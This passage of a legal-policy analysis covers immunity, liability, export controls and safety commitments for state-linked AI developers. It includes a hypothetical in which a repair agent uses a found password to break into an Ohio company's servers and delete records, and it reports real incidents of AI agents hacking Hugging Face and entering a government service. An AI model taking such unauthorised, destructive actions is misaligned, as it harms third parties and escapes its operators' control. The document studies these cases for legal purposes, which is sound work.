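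Instrumentalities can also owe punitive damages, which the FSIA forbids against states. In November 2025, a judge in a similar case brought by Mississippi awarded more than $25 billion against five Chinese defendants. Most of that was a penalty of $1,000 for each of about 20.8 million hoarded masks, gloves and other items. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, only one of the five, the Wuhan Institute of Virology, can lawfully owe such penalties.

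Two of the defendants, Hubei province and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, have begun to fight the Missouri judgment. On August 31, 2026, they asked the court to cancel it and dismiss the case, according to *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026) in The Epoch Times, an outlet hostile to the Chinese government. They argued that the court had no jurisdiction and that the judgment interfered in foreign affairs. Missouri said they were too late.

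The academy, the Wuhan institute and the Wuhan city government are also suing Missouri in China for defamation. The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026) reported in November that a Wuhan court has accepted the case. The plaintiffs reportedly want 356.44 billion yuan, about $53 billion. Since 2024, Chinese law has let courts give a foreign state less immunity if that state gives China less immunity. An American state that sues a Chinese AI laboratory could therefore face a countersuit in China, even if it never collects anything from the laboratory.

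### One accident, three kinds of developer

Tarn AI is an invented developer outside the United States and the EU. It sells an AI agent that repairs business software. While working for a paying customer, the agent finds a reused password, enters the servers of an Ohio freight company and deletes its records, causing $20 million in losses. Nobody at Tarn or in its government told the agent to do this.

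**Tarn is private.** The deletion is not the state's act under article 4, 5 or 8. The state would be responsible only for its own failure, such as ignoring a warning that Tarn's agents were breaking into foreign networks.

Tarn has no immunity, but the freight company must first show that Tarn has enough ties to the United States for an American court to hear the case. If Tarn has no American customers, the accident alone may not be enough. The freight company then needs a legal basis for its claim. The main US hacking statute rules out claims for negligent software design, and ordinary negligence law often excludes purely financial losses. If the freight company wins, Tarn pays damages up to the value of its assets and insurance.

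**The state owns 60% through a holding company.** The state owns all of the holding company, which owns 60% of Tarn. Tarn would be a state-owned enterprise under the USMCA, which counts indirect holdings. But because the state owns no Tarn shares directly, *Dole* prevents Tarn from claiming immunity under the FSIA based on ownership. Unless Tarn can show that it is an organ of the state, the American lawsuit proceeds as if Tarn were a private company.

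The state's 60% stake does not make the deletion an act of the state either. If Tarn loses, it must pay the damages, and *Bancec* and ordinary company law normally protect the state and the holding company from liability. If Tarn has only $5 million, the other $15 million goes unpaid.

If the state transferred the 60% stake into its own name before the freight company sued, Tarn would become an instrumentality. The commercial activity exception would probably still apply, because the agent was doing paid work and the damage occurred in Ohio. A judge would hear the case without a jury. But suing Tarn might become easier, because the Supreme Court held in *CC/Devas v. Antrix* (2025) that the FSIA does not require a state-owned defendant to have the usual ties to the United States if an immunity exception applies. The Court left open whether the Constitution requires them.

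**Suppose that Tarn is a ministry laboratory** with no separate legal identity. The deletion now counts as the state's act under article 4, and the lack of instructions is unlikely to matter. The US government can demand compensation if the deletion also breached an international obligation. Whether it did is uncertain, because states disagree about whether damaging a foreign computer system is unlawful in itself.

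The freight company can probably still sue, because the ministry was selling a service. Collecting any damages is much harder. The company could seize property that the ministry used in the United States for its agent business, such as a bank account that received customers' payments, but not an embassy or the country's central bank reserves.

If the agent had instead been taking part in a secret cyber operation, the commercial exception would probably not apply. The exception for property damage would probably not apply either, because the operation began abroad. The freight company would be least able to sue in this version, even though the state would be most clearly responsible.

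| Developer | The state's act? | Can the freight company sue in the US? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | No | Yes, if Tarn has enough US ties | Tarn, up to its assets and insurance |
| 60% state-owned through a holding company | No | The same | The same |
| Ministry laboratory selling a service | Yes | Probably | The state, if it chooses to or has suitable US assets |
| Ministry laboratory on a secret operation | Yes | Probably not | Nobody, unless the governments settle |

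The results for a British victim would differ mainly in two ways. The indirect 60% holding would be irrelevant, because Tarn would be a separate entity not exercising sovereign authority. If the ministry's laboratory lost a case, the victim could seek to enforce the judgment against any state property in commercial use in the UK, even if that property had no connection to the accident.

The 60% shareholding therefore matters less to the freight company than Tarn's assets and American customers. To protect foreign victims, a government could require every exporting developer to carry liability insurance and waive immunity in advance, without having to decide which developers are state-linked.

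### What EU law changes on December 9

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, will give European consumers another way to seek compensation for harm from products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start a day earlier. Products placed on the market before that date stay under the old rules, and victims will depend on the national laws that implement the directive.

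The EU Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It now expressly treats software as a product, and *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) says this includes AI systems and software as a service. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Importers of ordinary goods have been liable since the 1980s, so the main change is that software importers are now clearly liable too.

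Suppose a Dublin company sells Tarn's agent in the EU under Tarn's name, and the agent wipes a Lyon family's photographs. If the Dublin company counts as the importer, the family can sue it for the cost of restoring the photographs. The company has no sovereign immunity, so the family does not have to find out whether Tarn is private, state-owned or part of a ministry. If the case is too technically complex for the family to prove that the agent was defective, a judge can presume it was once the family has shown that a defect is likely.

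The directive would not help a French freight company with the same losses as the one in Ohio. It covers only damage to natural persons, according to the European Parliament summary, and excludes damage to data used for professional purposes. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive but has since withdrawn it, according to Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products*, so businesses must rely on national law.

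Consumers could also have nobody in the EU to sue. If Tarn sells the agent from its own website, there may be no importer, and it is unclear whether a representative appointed under the EU's AI Act would be liable instead. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds a free model into a paid product is liable for that product, but a person who downloads the model and runs it at home may have no claim.

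An importer that compensates a consumer can try to recover the money from the developer, but may then face the immunity rules that the consumer avoided. The Dublin company should therefore ask for insurance and a written waiver of immunity from lawsuits and asset seizure before it sells a state laboratory's agent.

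## The same tests applied to developers in six countries

Real developers are harder to classify than an invented one like Tarn, whose shareholdings are all known. They publish less about their ownership, and one company can have ties to several governments. The seven developers compared here come from China, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Russia, France and the United States.

Two of the seven developers are in Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital. G42 is a group of AI and data centre companies, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is a government research institute that builds the Falcon models. Humain, in Riyadh, develops Arabic-language models and is building data centres. Sber, Russia's largest bank, makes the GigaChat models. Mistral is a French start-up part-owned by Bpifrance, France's public investment bank. The other two are Zhipu and Anthropic.

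The table treats every country as a CPTPP member, and its last column assumes a civil suit in the United States. "Unconfirmed" means the holding exists but someone still has to check its size in a company register or filing.

| Developer | State ownership | Control rights | Headquarters test | US list status | State-owned enterprise (CPTPP wording) | Immunity in US courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
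| Zhipu (China) | Government bodies 4.9%, Tsinghua University 3.5% (December 2025 prospectus) | Founder and chairman (June 2026) | Covered | Entity List since January 2025 | No | None |
| G42 (UAE) | State fund Mubadala since 2020, size unknown | National security adviser chairs the board | Outside | No known listing (November 2025) | Unknown | Unknown |
| TII (UAE) | Part of the Abu Dhabi government | Government research council | Outside | No known listing | No, because it mainly does research | Probably, with exceptions |
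| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | State fund has a majority, exact split unconfirmed (October 2025) | Crown prince chairs the board | Outside | No known listing (November 2025) | Probably | Probably none based on ownership |
| Sber (Russia) | Finance ministry, 50% plus one share (since April 2020) | State has most of the votes | Covered | OFAC blocked it in April 2022 | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |
| Mistral (France) | Bpifrance minority, size unconfirmed (September 2025) | No known state control | Outside | No known listing | No | None |
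| Anthropic (US) | Foreign state funds, sizes unconfirmed (November 2026) | Founders and a trust | Outside | The Entity List is for foreign parties | No | None |

"Outside" means only that the company's head office is not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Since 2023, exporters have needed licences to send advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, whoever the buyer is.

### Zhipu's small state holding

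Judging by the figures in its prospectus, Zhipu is a private company. Government bodies and Tsinghua, a public university, together hold only 8.4% of its shares. Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026) names the founder, Tang Jie, and the chairman, Liu Debing, as the key controlling shareholders. Zhipu would therefore not be a state-owned enterprise under the CPTPP and could not claim immunity from an American lawsuit.

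The headquarters test and the Entity List still restrict what it can buy, and neither depends on who owns the shares.

The 8.4% may understate what state money does for Zhipu. Its local government investors helped it win contracts with state-owned enterprises, according to The Exchange Asia's *China’s AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers*. If that is right, Zhipu has a reason beyond their votes to keep those investors happy. Its revenue in 2024 was only 312.4 million yuan, so losing a few large state customers could hurt it badly. An official measuring its dependence on the state would learn more from a breakdown of its customers than from the share register.

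In June 2026 Zhipu, then formally called Knowledge Atlas Technology in English, proposed to issue shares in Shanghai and to rename itself Z.AI Co., Ltd. The new shares would dilute existing shareholders unless they buy some. The new name would not lift the Entity List restrictions, but an exporter who searches the list only for the name on an invoice might miss the entry.

### State majorities at Sber and Humain

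Sber is state-linked on almost every test. Russia's finance ministry bought 50% plus one share from the central bank in April 2020. The ministry has about 52% of the votes because Sber's preference shares normally carry no vote.

OFAC blocked Sber on April 6, 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Britain froze its assets the same day. Sber launched GigaChat in 2023, so the chatbot cannot have been the reason. The sanctions also don't depend on the size of the state's stake. If the ministry sold half its shares, Sber might no longer be a state-owned enterprise in trade law, but it would stay blocked until OFAC removed it from the sanctions list. OFAC's 50% rule extends the restrictions to any company that Sber owns at least half of, including one that only writes software.

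An American court has already considered whether Sber is immune from suit. In *Schansman v. Sberbank* (2025), the family of an American killed when a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine accused the bank of processing payments for Russian-backed separatists. The federal appeals court in New York accepted that the ministry's stake made Sber an instrumentality of Russia, even though the ministry bought the stake after the family had sued. But the court let the case continue because the alleged conduct fell under the exception for commercial activity. A customer who suffered losses from GigaChat could probably use the same exception. Collecting damages would be harder, since the customer would normally need OFAC's permission to take any assets frozen by sanctions.

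Humain has a weaker claim to immunity than Sber, even though the Saudi state indirectly owns more of Humain than Russia owns of Sber. The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, set up Humain in May 2025. That October, the fund and the state oil company Aramco agreed outline terms that would give Aramco a significant minority stake and leave the fund with a majority. The fund and Aramco are legally separate from the state, so under the *Dole* ruling the state does not own Humain's shares. Russia's finance ministry is part of the government, so its stake in Sber counts as state ownership.

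Humain could argue instead that it is an organ of the state. It has some evidence, since the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, chairs its board and the government uses it to carry out national AI policy. Its indirect ownership matters less in trade law. The CPTPP's clause on shares would not cover Humain, but its clauses on votes and board appointments probably would.

### Who owns G42

G42's ownership is much harder to establish. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* traces G42's funding to the Royal Group, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed's business empire, which launched G42 in 2018. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, acquired a stake in 2020, and the American investment firm Silver Lake invested $800 million the next year. G42 rarely discloses how much investors put into its equity, so the state's percentage is unknown.

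Even a full share register might not settle whether the company is state-owned. Sheikh Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, while the Royal Group is nominally a private business. An ownership test that counts only ministries and state funds would exclude the group's shares, while one that also counts the ruling family's holdings would include them and could classify the same company as state-owned. None of the definitions in US law or the trade agreements was written to address this problem.

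G42's status is clearer under the control test. According to Silver Lake, when it invested, Sheikh Tahnoon chaired G42's board, whose members also included the chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department and the chief executive of Mubadala. The board has changed since then, but a company whose chairman runs national security can hardly be independent of the government on security matters. This is stronger evidence of state control than a party committee at a private Chinese company, because the officials sit on the body that makes the company's decisions.

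G42 is also part of a set of overlapping investments that makes ownership percentages misleading. Khazna Data Centers (2025) named G42 as its majority shareholder when it announced that Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, had bought minority stakes. Mubadala and G42 were MGX's founding partners. Someone adding up Abu Dhabi's interest in Khazna could therefore count the same money twice, once through G42 and again through MGX.

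TII is much simpler to classify. It belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body, so it is part of the state under both the ownership and control tests. But it would not be a state-owned enterprise under the CPTPP, because its main work is research. Many of the CPTPP's duties might also not apply to G42, because Abu Dhabi is one of seven emirates in a federation and could count as a regional government.

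### The terms on which G42 and Humain got American chips

G42 used to have extensive ties to China. It worked with the equipment maker Huawei, and its investment fund had stakes in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both China and the United States. In February 2024 the company said its fund had sold its Chinese investments.

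In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. The two companies backed the deal with a binding agreement that gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises.

These were substantial changes, and inspectors could check at least the first by looking at the equipment in the data centres. The share sales are harder to assess without knowing who bought the shares. A sale to another Abu Dhabi fund would take the Chinese investments off G42's books without reducing the emirate's interest in those companies.

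President Trump agreed to a wider AI partnership with the UAE in May 2025. According to press reports, the preliminary terms would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. However, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reports that the first licences under the agreement went to American customers such as Oracle for projects in the UAE. This let the United States start with companies it already had legal authority over.

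On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department approved direct sales to G42 and Humain. According to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each company can buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The American Bazaar called this a reversal, because the US government had opposed direct exports to state-backed AI companies in the Gulf for fear that the technology would reach China.

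The approvals require both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS monitors whether they do (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The detailed terms are not public, and people familiar with the decision would not describe the security conditions to Hawkins (*US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the conditions ban Chinese customers altogether, let American inspectors into the buildings or specify what happens after a breach.

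The November 2026 rule on remote access sets at least one public limit. Since 334 B200s are enough to cross its threshold and the GB300 is more powerful, G42 could rent out less than 1% of its 35,000 chips to Chinese-headquartered customers before it needed a licence. The restriction depends on who G42's customers are, so it would be the same if G42 were entirely private.

The approvals also tie G42 and Humain to the United States. Both have state backing at home, but the US government decides whether they get their next shipment of chips. On some questions, such as whether to buy from Huawei, it may therefore have more influence than their shareholders.

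### Foreign state funds in Anthropic

Several foreign governments have invested in Anthropic through their funds. GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 (GIC, 2026). GIC also co-led the $65 billion round in May, in which Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, and MGX were significant investors. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part as well, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

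MGX then bought more shares in Anthropic's public offering. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the end of the first day's trading on November 19. The gain does not show what percentage of Anthropic the fund owns.

The percentage matters less than usual because Anthropic has separated ownership from votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share, of which these four affect who controls the company:

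- Class A shares, which the public bought, carry one vote each and a claim on profits.
- Class N shares carry the same claim on profits but no general vote. Their holders are mainly business partners.
- A single Class F share gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1% of the general vote, with no claim on profits.
- Class T shares let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elect most of the board.

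The trust elects four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in the general vote (Zinner 2026, in *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders can win that vote on their own. A state fund that bought a tenth of the Class A shares would have just under 5% of the general vote and could not elect a director against the founders' wishes. Even an investor that bought every Class A share would have a minority of the votes.

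Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering, according to Zinner, but their Class N shares give them no general vote. The preliminary filing had projected 14.7% and 13.7%, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported. The figures differ partly because the filing assumed a price of $74 a share, while Anthropic (2026) sold them at $83, so Google's investment of roughly $10 billion bought fewer shares. Two documents a few days apart can thus give different holdings without either being wrong, so a classification should state which one it uses.

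A large private investor may gain influence without votes, through technical information or regular meetings with management. For this reason, CFIUS can review some foreign investments in sensitive technology companies even if the investor gains no control. Such access would matter more here than in most companies because MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, and G42, an Emirati developer, was one of MGX's founding partners. G42 is therefore linked to a fund with stakes in three of its American rivals. There is no evidence that MGX has passed on anything confidential, but an investigator would learn more from its information rights than from the size of its stakes.

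None of this makes Anthropic an Emirati, Qatari or Singaporean company under any of the tests. If a minority stake were enough, MGX's investments would link Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to the UAE state, and GIC's would also link Anthropic to the Singaporean state. An official could then learn almost nothing from the "state-linked" label about whose instructions a company follows.

The US government has more power over Anthropic than any other government. It has no known stake in the company, but its June 2026 directive led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. A foreign ministry that used a list of shareholders to work out which state could interrupt its access to Claude would get the wrong answer.

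Mistral also has backing from more than one state. Bpifrance, a French public bank, is a shareholder. Mistral also plans to develop up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France with Bpifrance and MGX, an Emirati fund, and would have priority access to it, according to Varghese. If Mistral came to depend on that capacity, Bpifrance and MGX could both have more influence as suppliers than Bpifrance has as a shareholder. The project is still only a plan, and priority access would not stop Mistral from buying capacity elsewhere.

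### Company facts and alliances

We can separate the two causes by imagining each developer in another country with the same owners, voting rights and customers. Four columns of the table would hardly change. A company with an 8.4% state holding is private in trade law whether the state is China or France, and a laboratory inside a ministry is part of the state in either country. US immunity law makes an exception for countries that the US government designates as sponsors of terrorism, but none of the six is on that list.

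The other two columns, headquarters and list status, could change completely. If Zhipu had the same shareholders but did the same research in Paris for the French armed forces, the headquarters test would not apply to it, and BIS would be very unlikely to put it on the Entity List.

Like Zhipu, Mistral has a state investor, and in January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use its models. Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. BIS listed Zhipu over the military value of its research, and a Chinese official could make much the same complaint about both Western companies. BIS treats Zhipu differently from them because of whose military benefits. That distinction is sensible for an export control agency, but it reflects the relationship between governments rather than how closely each company is tied to its own state.

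TII and the Beijing Academy of AI are both state-backed laboratories that publish models, but only the academy is on the Entity List. TII is not known to have faced an accusation like the one BIS made against the academy, so conduct may explain some of the difference. But even if TII built models for the Emirati armed forces, that would not by itself lead BIS to list it.

G42 is the clearest case in which a company's own actions mattered. It removed Chinese equipment and sold Chinese investments before it got its chips, while its chairman and its tie to Abu Dhabi stayed the same. Alliances also played a large part. Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* notes that the approvals came during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, when Trump also announced that Saudi Arabia would become a major non-NATO ally. Humain was then six months old and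 had little record to judge, so its approval must have rested mostly on the relationship between the two governments.

### Whether allies' state companies deserve gentler treatment

The argument for unequal treatment is that BIS uses export controls to keep chips away from particular militaries, so state ownership matters only as evidence of where the chips might go. A state-owned buyer in a friendly country may be a smaller risk than a private buyer in a hostile one. State control can even help, because a government that signs an agreement with Washington can make its own company comply, but may struggle to do the same with a private developer it has no hold over.

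*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the approvals as part of a wider American policy of "Compute Diplomacy". Soliman argues that settling security standards now gives emerging markets a reason to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives. If Washington refused every state-linked buyer, Gulf governments could turn to Huawei, and American officials would have no say over how anyone used the equipment.

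This is a good argument for selling chips to the Gulf on strict terms, but it doesn't establish that the present terms are strict. Soliman's point depends on standards that other countries can see and decide to meet, and the conditions for G42 and Humain are unpublished. A Malaysian company that wanted the same treatment would not know what to offer. It already has one disadvantage, because the November rule singles out five countries for diversion risk, including Malaysia but no Gulf state.

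The objection is that a test no longer works if friends of the government can fail it without consequences. Chinese officials can then say that "state-linked" simply means Chinese, and cite Humain as proof. Companies have less reason to give up their state ties, because a visit by their head of state may help them more. The government also finds it harder to answer suspicions of favouritism. Democratic senators criticised MGX's use of a Trump family business's digital currency to make a $2 billion investment in 2025, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. Published conditions would have given the administration a better defence.

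WTO members must normally treat each other's trade equally, and China filed a complaint about the American chip controls in December 2022. The United States relies on the WTO exception for essential security interests. That exception fits a claim about military risk much better than an objection to state ownership, which would be hard to maintain after the United States approved sales to state-owned Humain.

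Alliances can also change while exported chips are still in use. Sber built two supercomputers with Nvidia chips, in 2019 and 2021, when American companies could still sell to it, and the 2022 sanctions could not bring those chips back. Abu Dhabi is a far closer partner than Moscow was, but G42 will also still have its chips if relations worsen, so the conditions of sale need to work under a less friendly government.

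The objection is strongest against officials who present a diplomatic decision as a finding about the company. It is much weaker if they first record that Humain is state-owned and then explain why they will allow sales to it anyway. BIS could do this without revealing sensitive security details about any one site. It would need to publish the general conditions, such as limits on Chinese customers and rights of inspection, and say whether a state-linked developer from another country could qualify by accepting them. If only certain governments' companies can apply, exporters should at least know that the decision depends on the government.

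## Who signs an AI safety commitment, and in what capacity

The Commerce Department could set conditions for G42 because G42 wanted American chips. Safety commitments are seldom backed by that much leverage, so their value depends on who signed them and what the signer had the power to promise.

Suppose negotiators want a country's only advanced developer to test each new model for help with biological weapons before releasing it. They could ask for any of these promises:

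- The developer promises to run the tests. Its government has promised nothing, and could order a release without tests or fund a second developer that skips them.
- The government promises that every developer in its territory will run the tests. It then has to pass a law or use powers it already has, and the developer must comply whether or not it agreed.
- The government promises to test the models that it builds or uses itself. This covers a ministry's laboratory but not a private start-up selling to the public.

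The head of a state laboratory can normally make commitments only for the laboratory, not for the state. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind a state to a treaty because of their office, while most other people need written authority. Without it, a ministry laboratory's signature does not commit the state, even though the laboratory's actions can count as the state's.

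### What the Seoul signatories promised

In May 2024, 16 developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the UK. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists them together, with the same duties for all. Zhipu, G42 and Abu Dhabi's state laboratory, TII, signed alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The text calls them "organisations", but the UK government announced them all, including TII, as companies.

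Each signatory agreed to assess its models' risks and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. It promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. It also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary and contain no procedure for expelling a signatory.

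The duties are the same, but they work differently for a state body because they involve the signatory's "home government", which the text defines by where the organisation is headquartered. Signatories should set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home government where appropriate, and should share with it details that are too sensitive to publish. Anthropic's home government is an outside check, but TII's also runs TII, so the same officials could propose a threshold and approve it. Zhipu would share its sensitive findings with the Chinese government, which would not reassure a foreign government worried about military use.

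The thresholds should also align with international agreements that the company's home government has joined. A company's commitment can therefore expand when its government signs a new agreement, but the governments of these three developers signed little in Seoul. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China or the UAE. The next day, ministers from 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The UAE joined that statement, but China did not. The UAE promised only to work on thresholds with other governments, not to make TII keep its own commitment.

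The signatories' record since then is mixed. A December 2025 survey by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, covered twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. They included G42 but not Zhipu, TII, IBM or Mistral. State ties therefore don't predict very well which signatories published a policy, since G42 had done so when some private Western companies had not.

At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, developers made new voluntary commitments on sharing aggregated data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages. These commitments did not replace the Seoul promises on severe risks.

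### What the Entity List changed for Zhipu

The US added Zhipu to its Entity List eight months after the Seoul summit, but this did not cancel Zhipu's signature or release it from its promises. The organisers kept recruiting signatories, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined on February 7, 2025.

The limits on supplying Zhipu can cover chips, software and unpublished technical information. They generally do not apply to published information or to research results that scientists intend to publish. An American laboratory could therefore still publish a test for dangerous capabilities, and Zhipu could use it.

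A 2022 BIS rule, widened in 2024, lets companies share certain technology and software with listed parties while developing technical standards. BIS did this because American companies had been avoiding standards meetings that Huawei attended, for fear of breaking the export rules.

Joint work is harder. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which each party pursues a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. Writing a safety framework needs only coordination, so the listing did not stop Zhipu from writing one. External testing, which Zhipu also endorsed in Seoul, often needs collaboration. An American testing company might need a licence to send Zhipu an unpublished set of test questions or a detailed technical report, and BIS would review the application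 under a presumption of denial.

Some researchers will avoid even the permitted work. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics may be expected under national guidance to check their collaborators against sanctions lists, and a university lawyer who finds Zhipu on a list may say no. This would hinder work on verification methods and shared protocols, which the paper identifies as promising areas for cooperation between rivals. BIS could reduce this problem by publishing a narrow authorisation for safety testing. The authorisation would not have to allow any chip sales, and it would let a listed developer get help with promises that the American government wants it to keep.

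### How European rules treat public and private developers

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a convention on AI under which a government's duties depend on whether a developer is part of the state or working for it. Governments that join must apply the whole convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, they must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. Each government declares whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking other appropriate measures.

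How the convention applies to a developer depends largely on what the developer is doing. If a private developer decides benefit claims for a ministry, the government must apply the convention in full to that work. The government has more freedom over how to treat the same developer's public chatbot. A state-owned company that sells ordinary commercial software and has no official powers would probably count as a private actor, however large the state's stake.

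Governments do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. A ministry could therefore remove a risky model from the convention's scope by moving the project to the armed forces.

The United States, the UK and the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. It takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. None had done so by autumn 2025, so a negotiator who wants to rely on the convention should check the Council's treaty register for later ratifications.

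The EU's AI Act (2024) depends much less on who owns a developer. It excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. It excludes foreign public authorities only when they use AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states and provide adequate safeguards for people's rights.

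The second exclusion would not exempt TII from the Act if it released its Falcon models in the EU. The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so TII would have a provider's duties, as Mistral does, although the Act relaxes some of them for open-source models. If an army then used Falcon only for defence, the Act would not cover that use, but it would still cover TII's release to the public.

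The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, published in July 2025. By that August, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed, along with some smaller companies. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Zhipu, G42 and TII were not among the signatories.

A missing signature matters less for the EU code than it did in Seoul, where a developer that did not sign had promised nothing. Any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has duties under the Act, whether or not it signs the code, so Meta's refusal to sign did not exempt it. Signing gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies.

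### The US-China incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The two governments published almost the same text. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council promised one for "AI incidents".

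Neither version states whether an incident at a private laboratory counts as reportable. Two days before the November summit, the governments had not publicly defined a reportable incident or said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article paraphrases Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying each government could warn the other about a serious incident involving "its SI models", which could mean models the government owns or any model from its country.

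The broader reading makes much more sense. Private companies build the most advanced American models, so a channel for government models alone would miss most of the danger. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the original American proposal also covered incidents that could threaten national security. That description depends on the harm, not on who owns the model.

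Recent incidents also fit the broader reading. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system, Beijing would have wanted to know quickly whether the American government was responsible.

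Even on the broader reading, neither government has publicly promised to make its laboratories report incidents, and the US government cannot pass on a warning about an incident it doesn't know about. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but those reports go to the state's emergency services office. Lim and Kok say private-sector involvement is missing from the plan.

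The governments could borrow their wording from the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which countries adopted after the Chernobyl disaster and which the United States and China have joined. It covers accidents at facilities of a state or of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control", so a government has to report a serious accident at a private power station as well as at a state one. An AI version should add that a government does not admit to causing an incident by sending an alert, because officials might otherwise delay a warning while lawyers discussed responsibility.

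### What the November talks produced

Before the summit, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he instead emphasised military AI. In an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In his words, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

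This agreement extends one from November 2024, when the two countries' leaders said that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It covers the states' own conduct, but it could still affect private developers' products. An army that runs a private company's model in a targeting system has to involve a human before launching a major operation. The company itself has promised nothing, and the agreement does not limit what the company sells to other customers.

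Bessent's reported remarks left unclear which incidents the channel covers. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety management, but it is a brief summary that does not describe the guardrails, so it is weak evidence of any new duty. A promise about private developers looks unlikely for now, because a government that opposes regulating its companies can promise other governments little on their behalf. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global AI regulation in Shenzhen, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

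### How each error weakens a commitment

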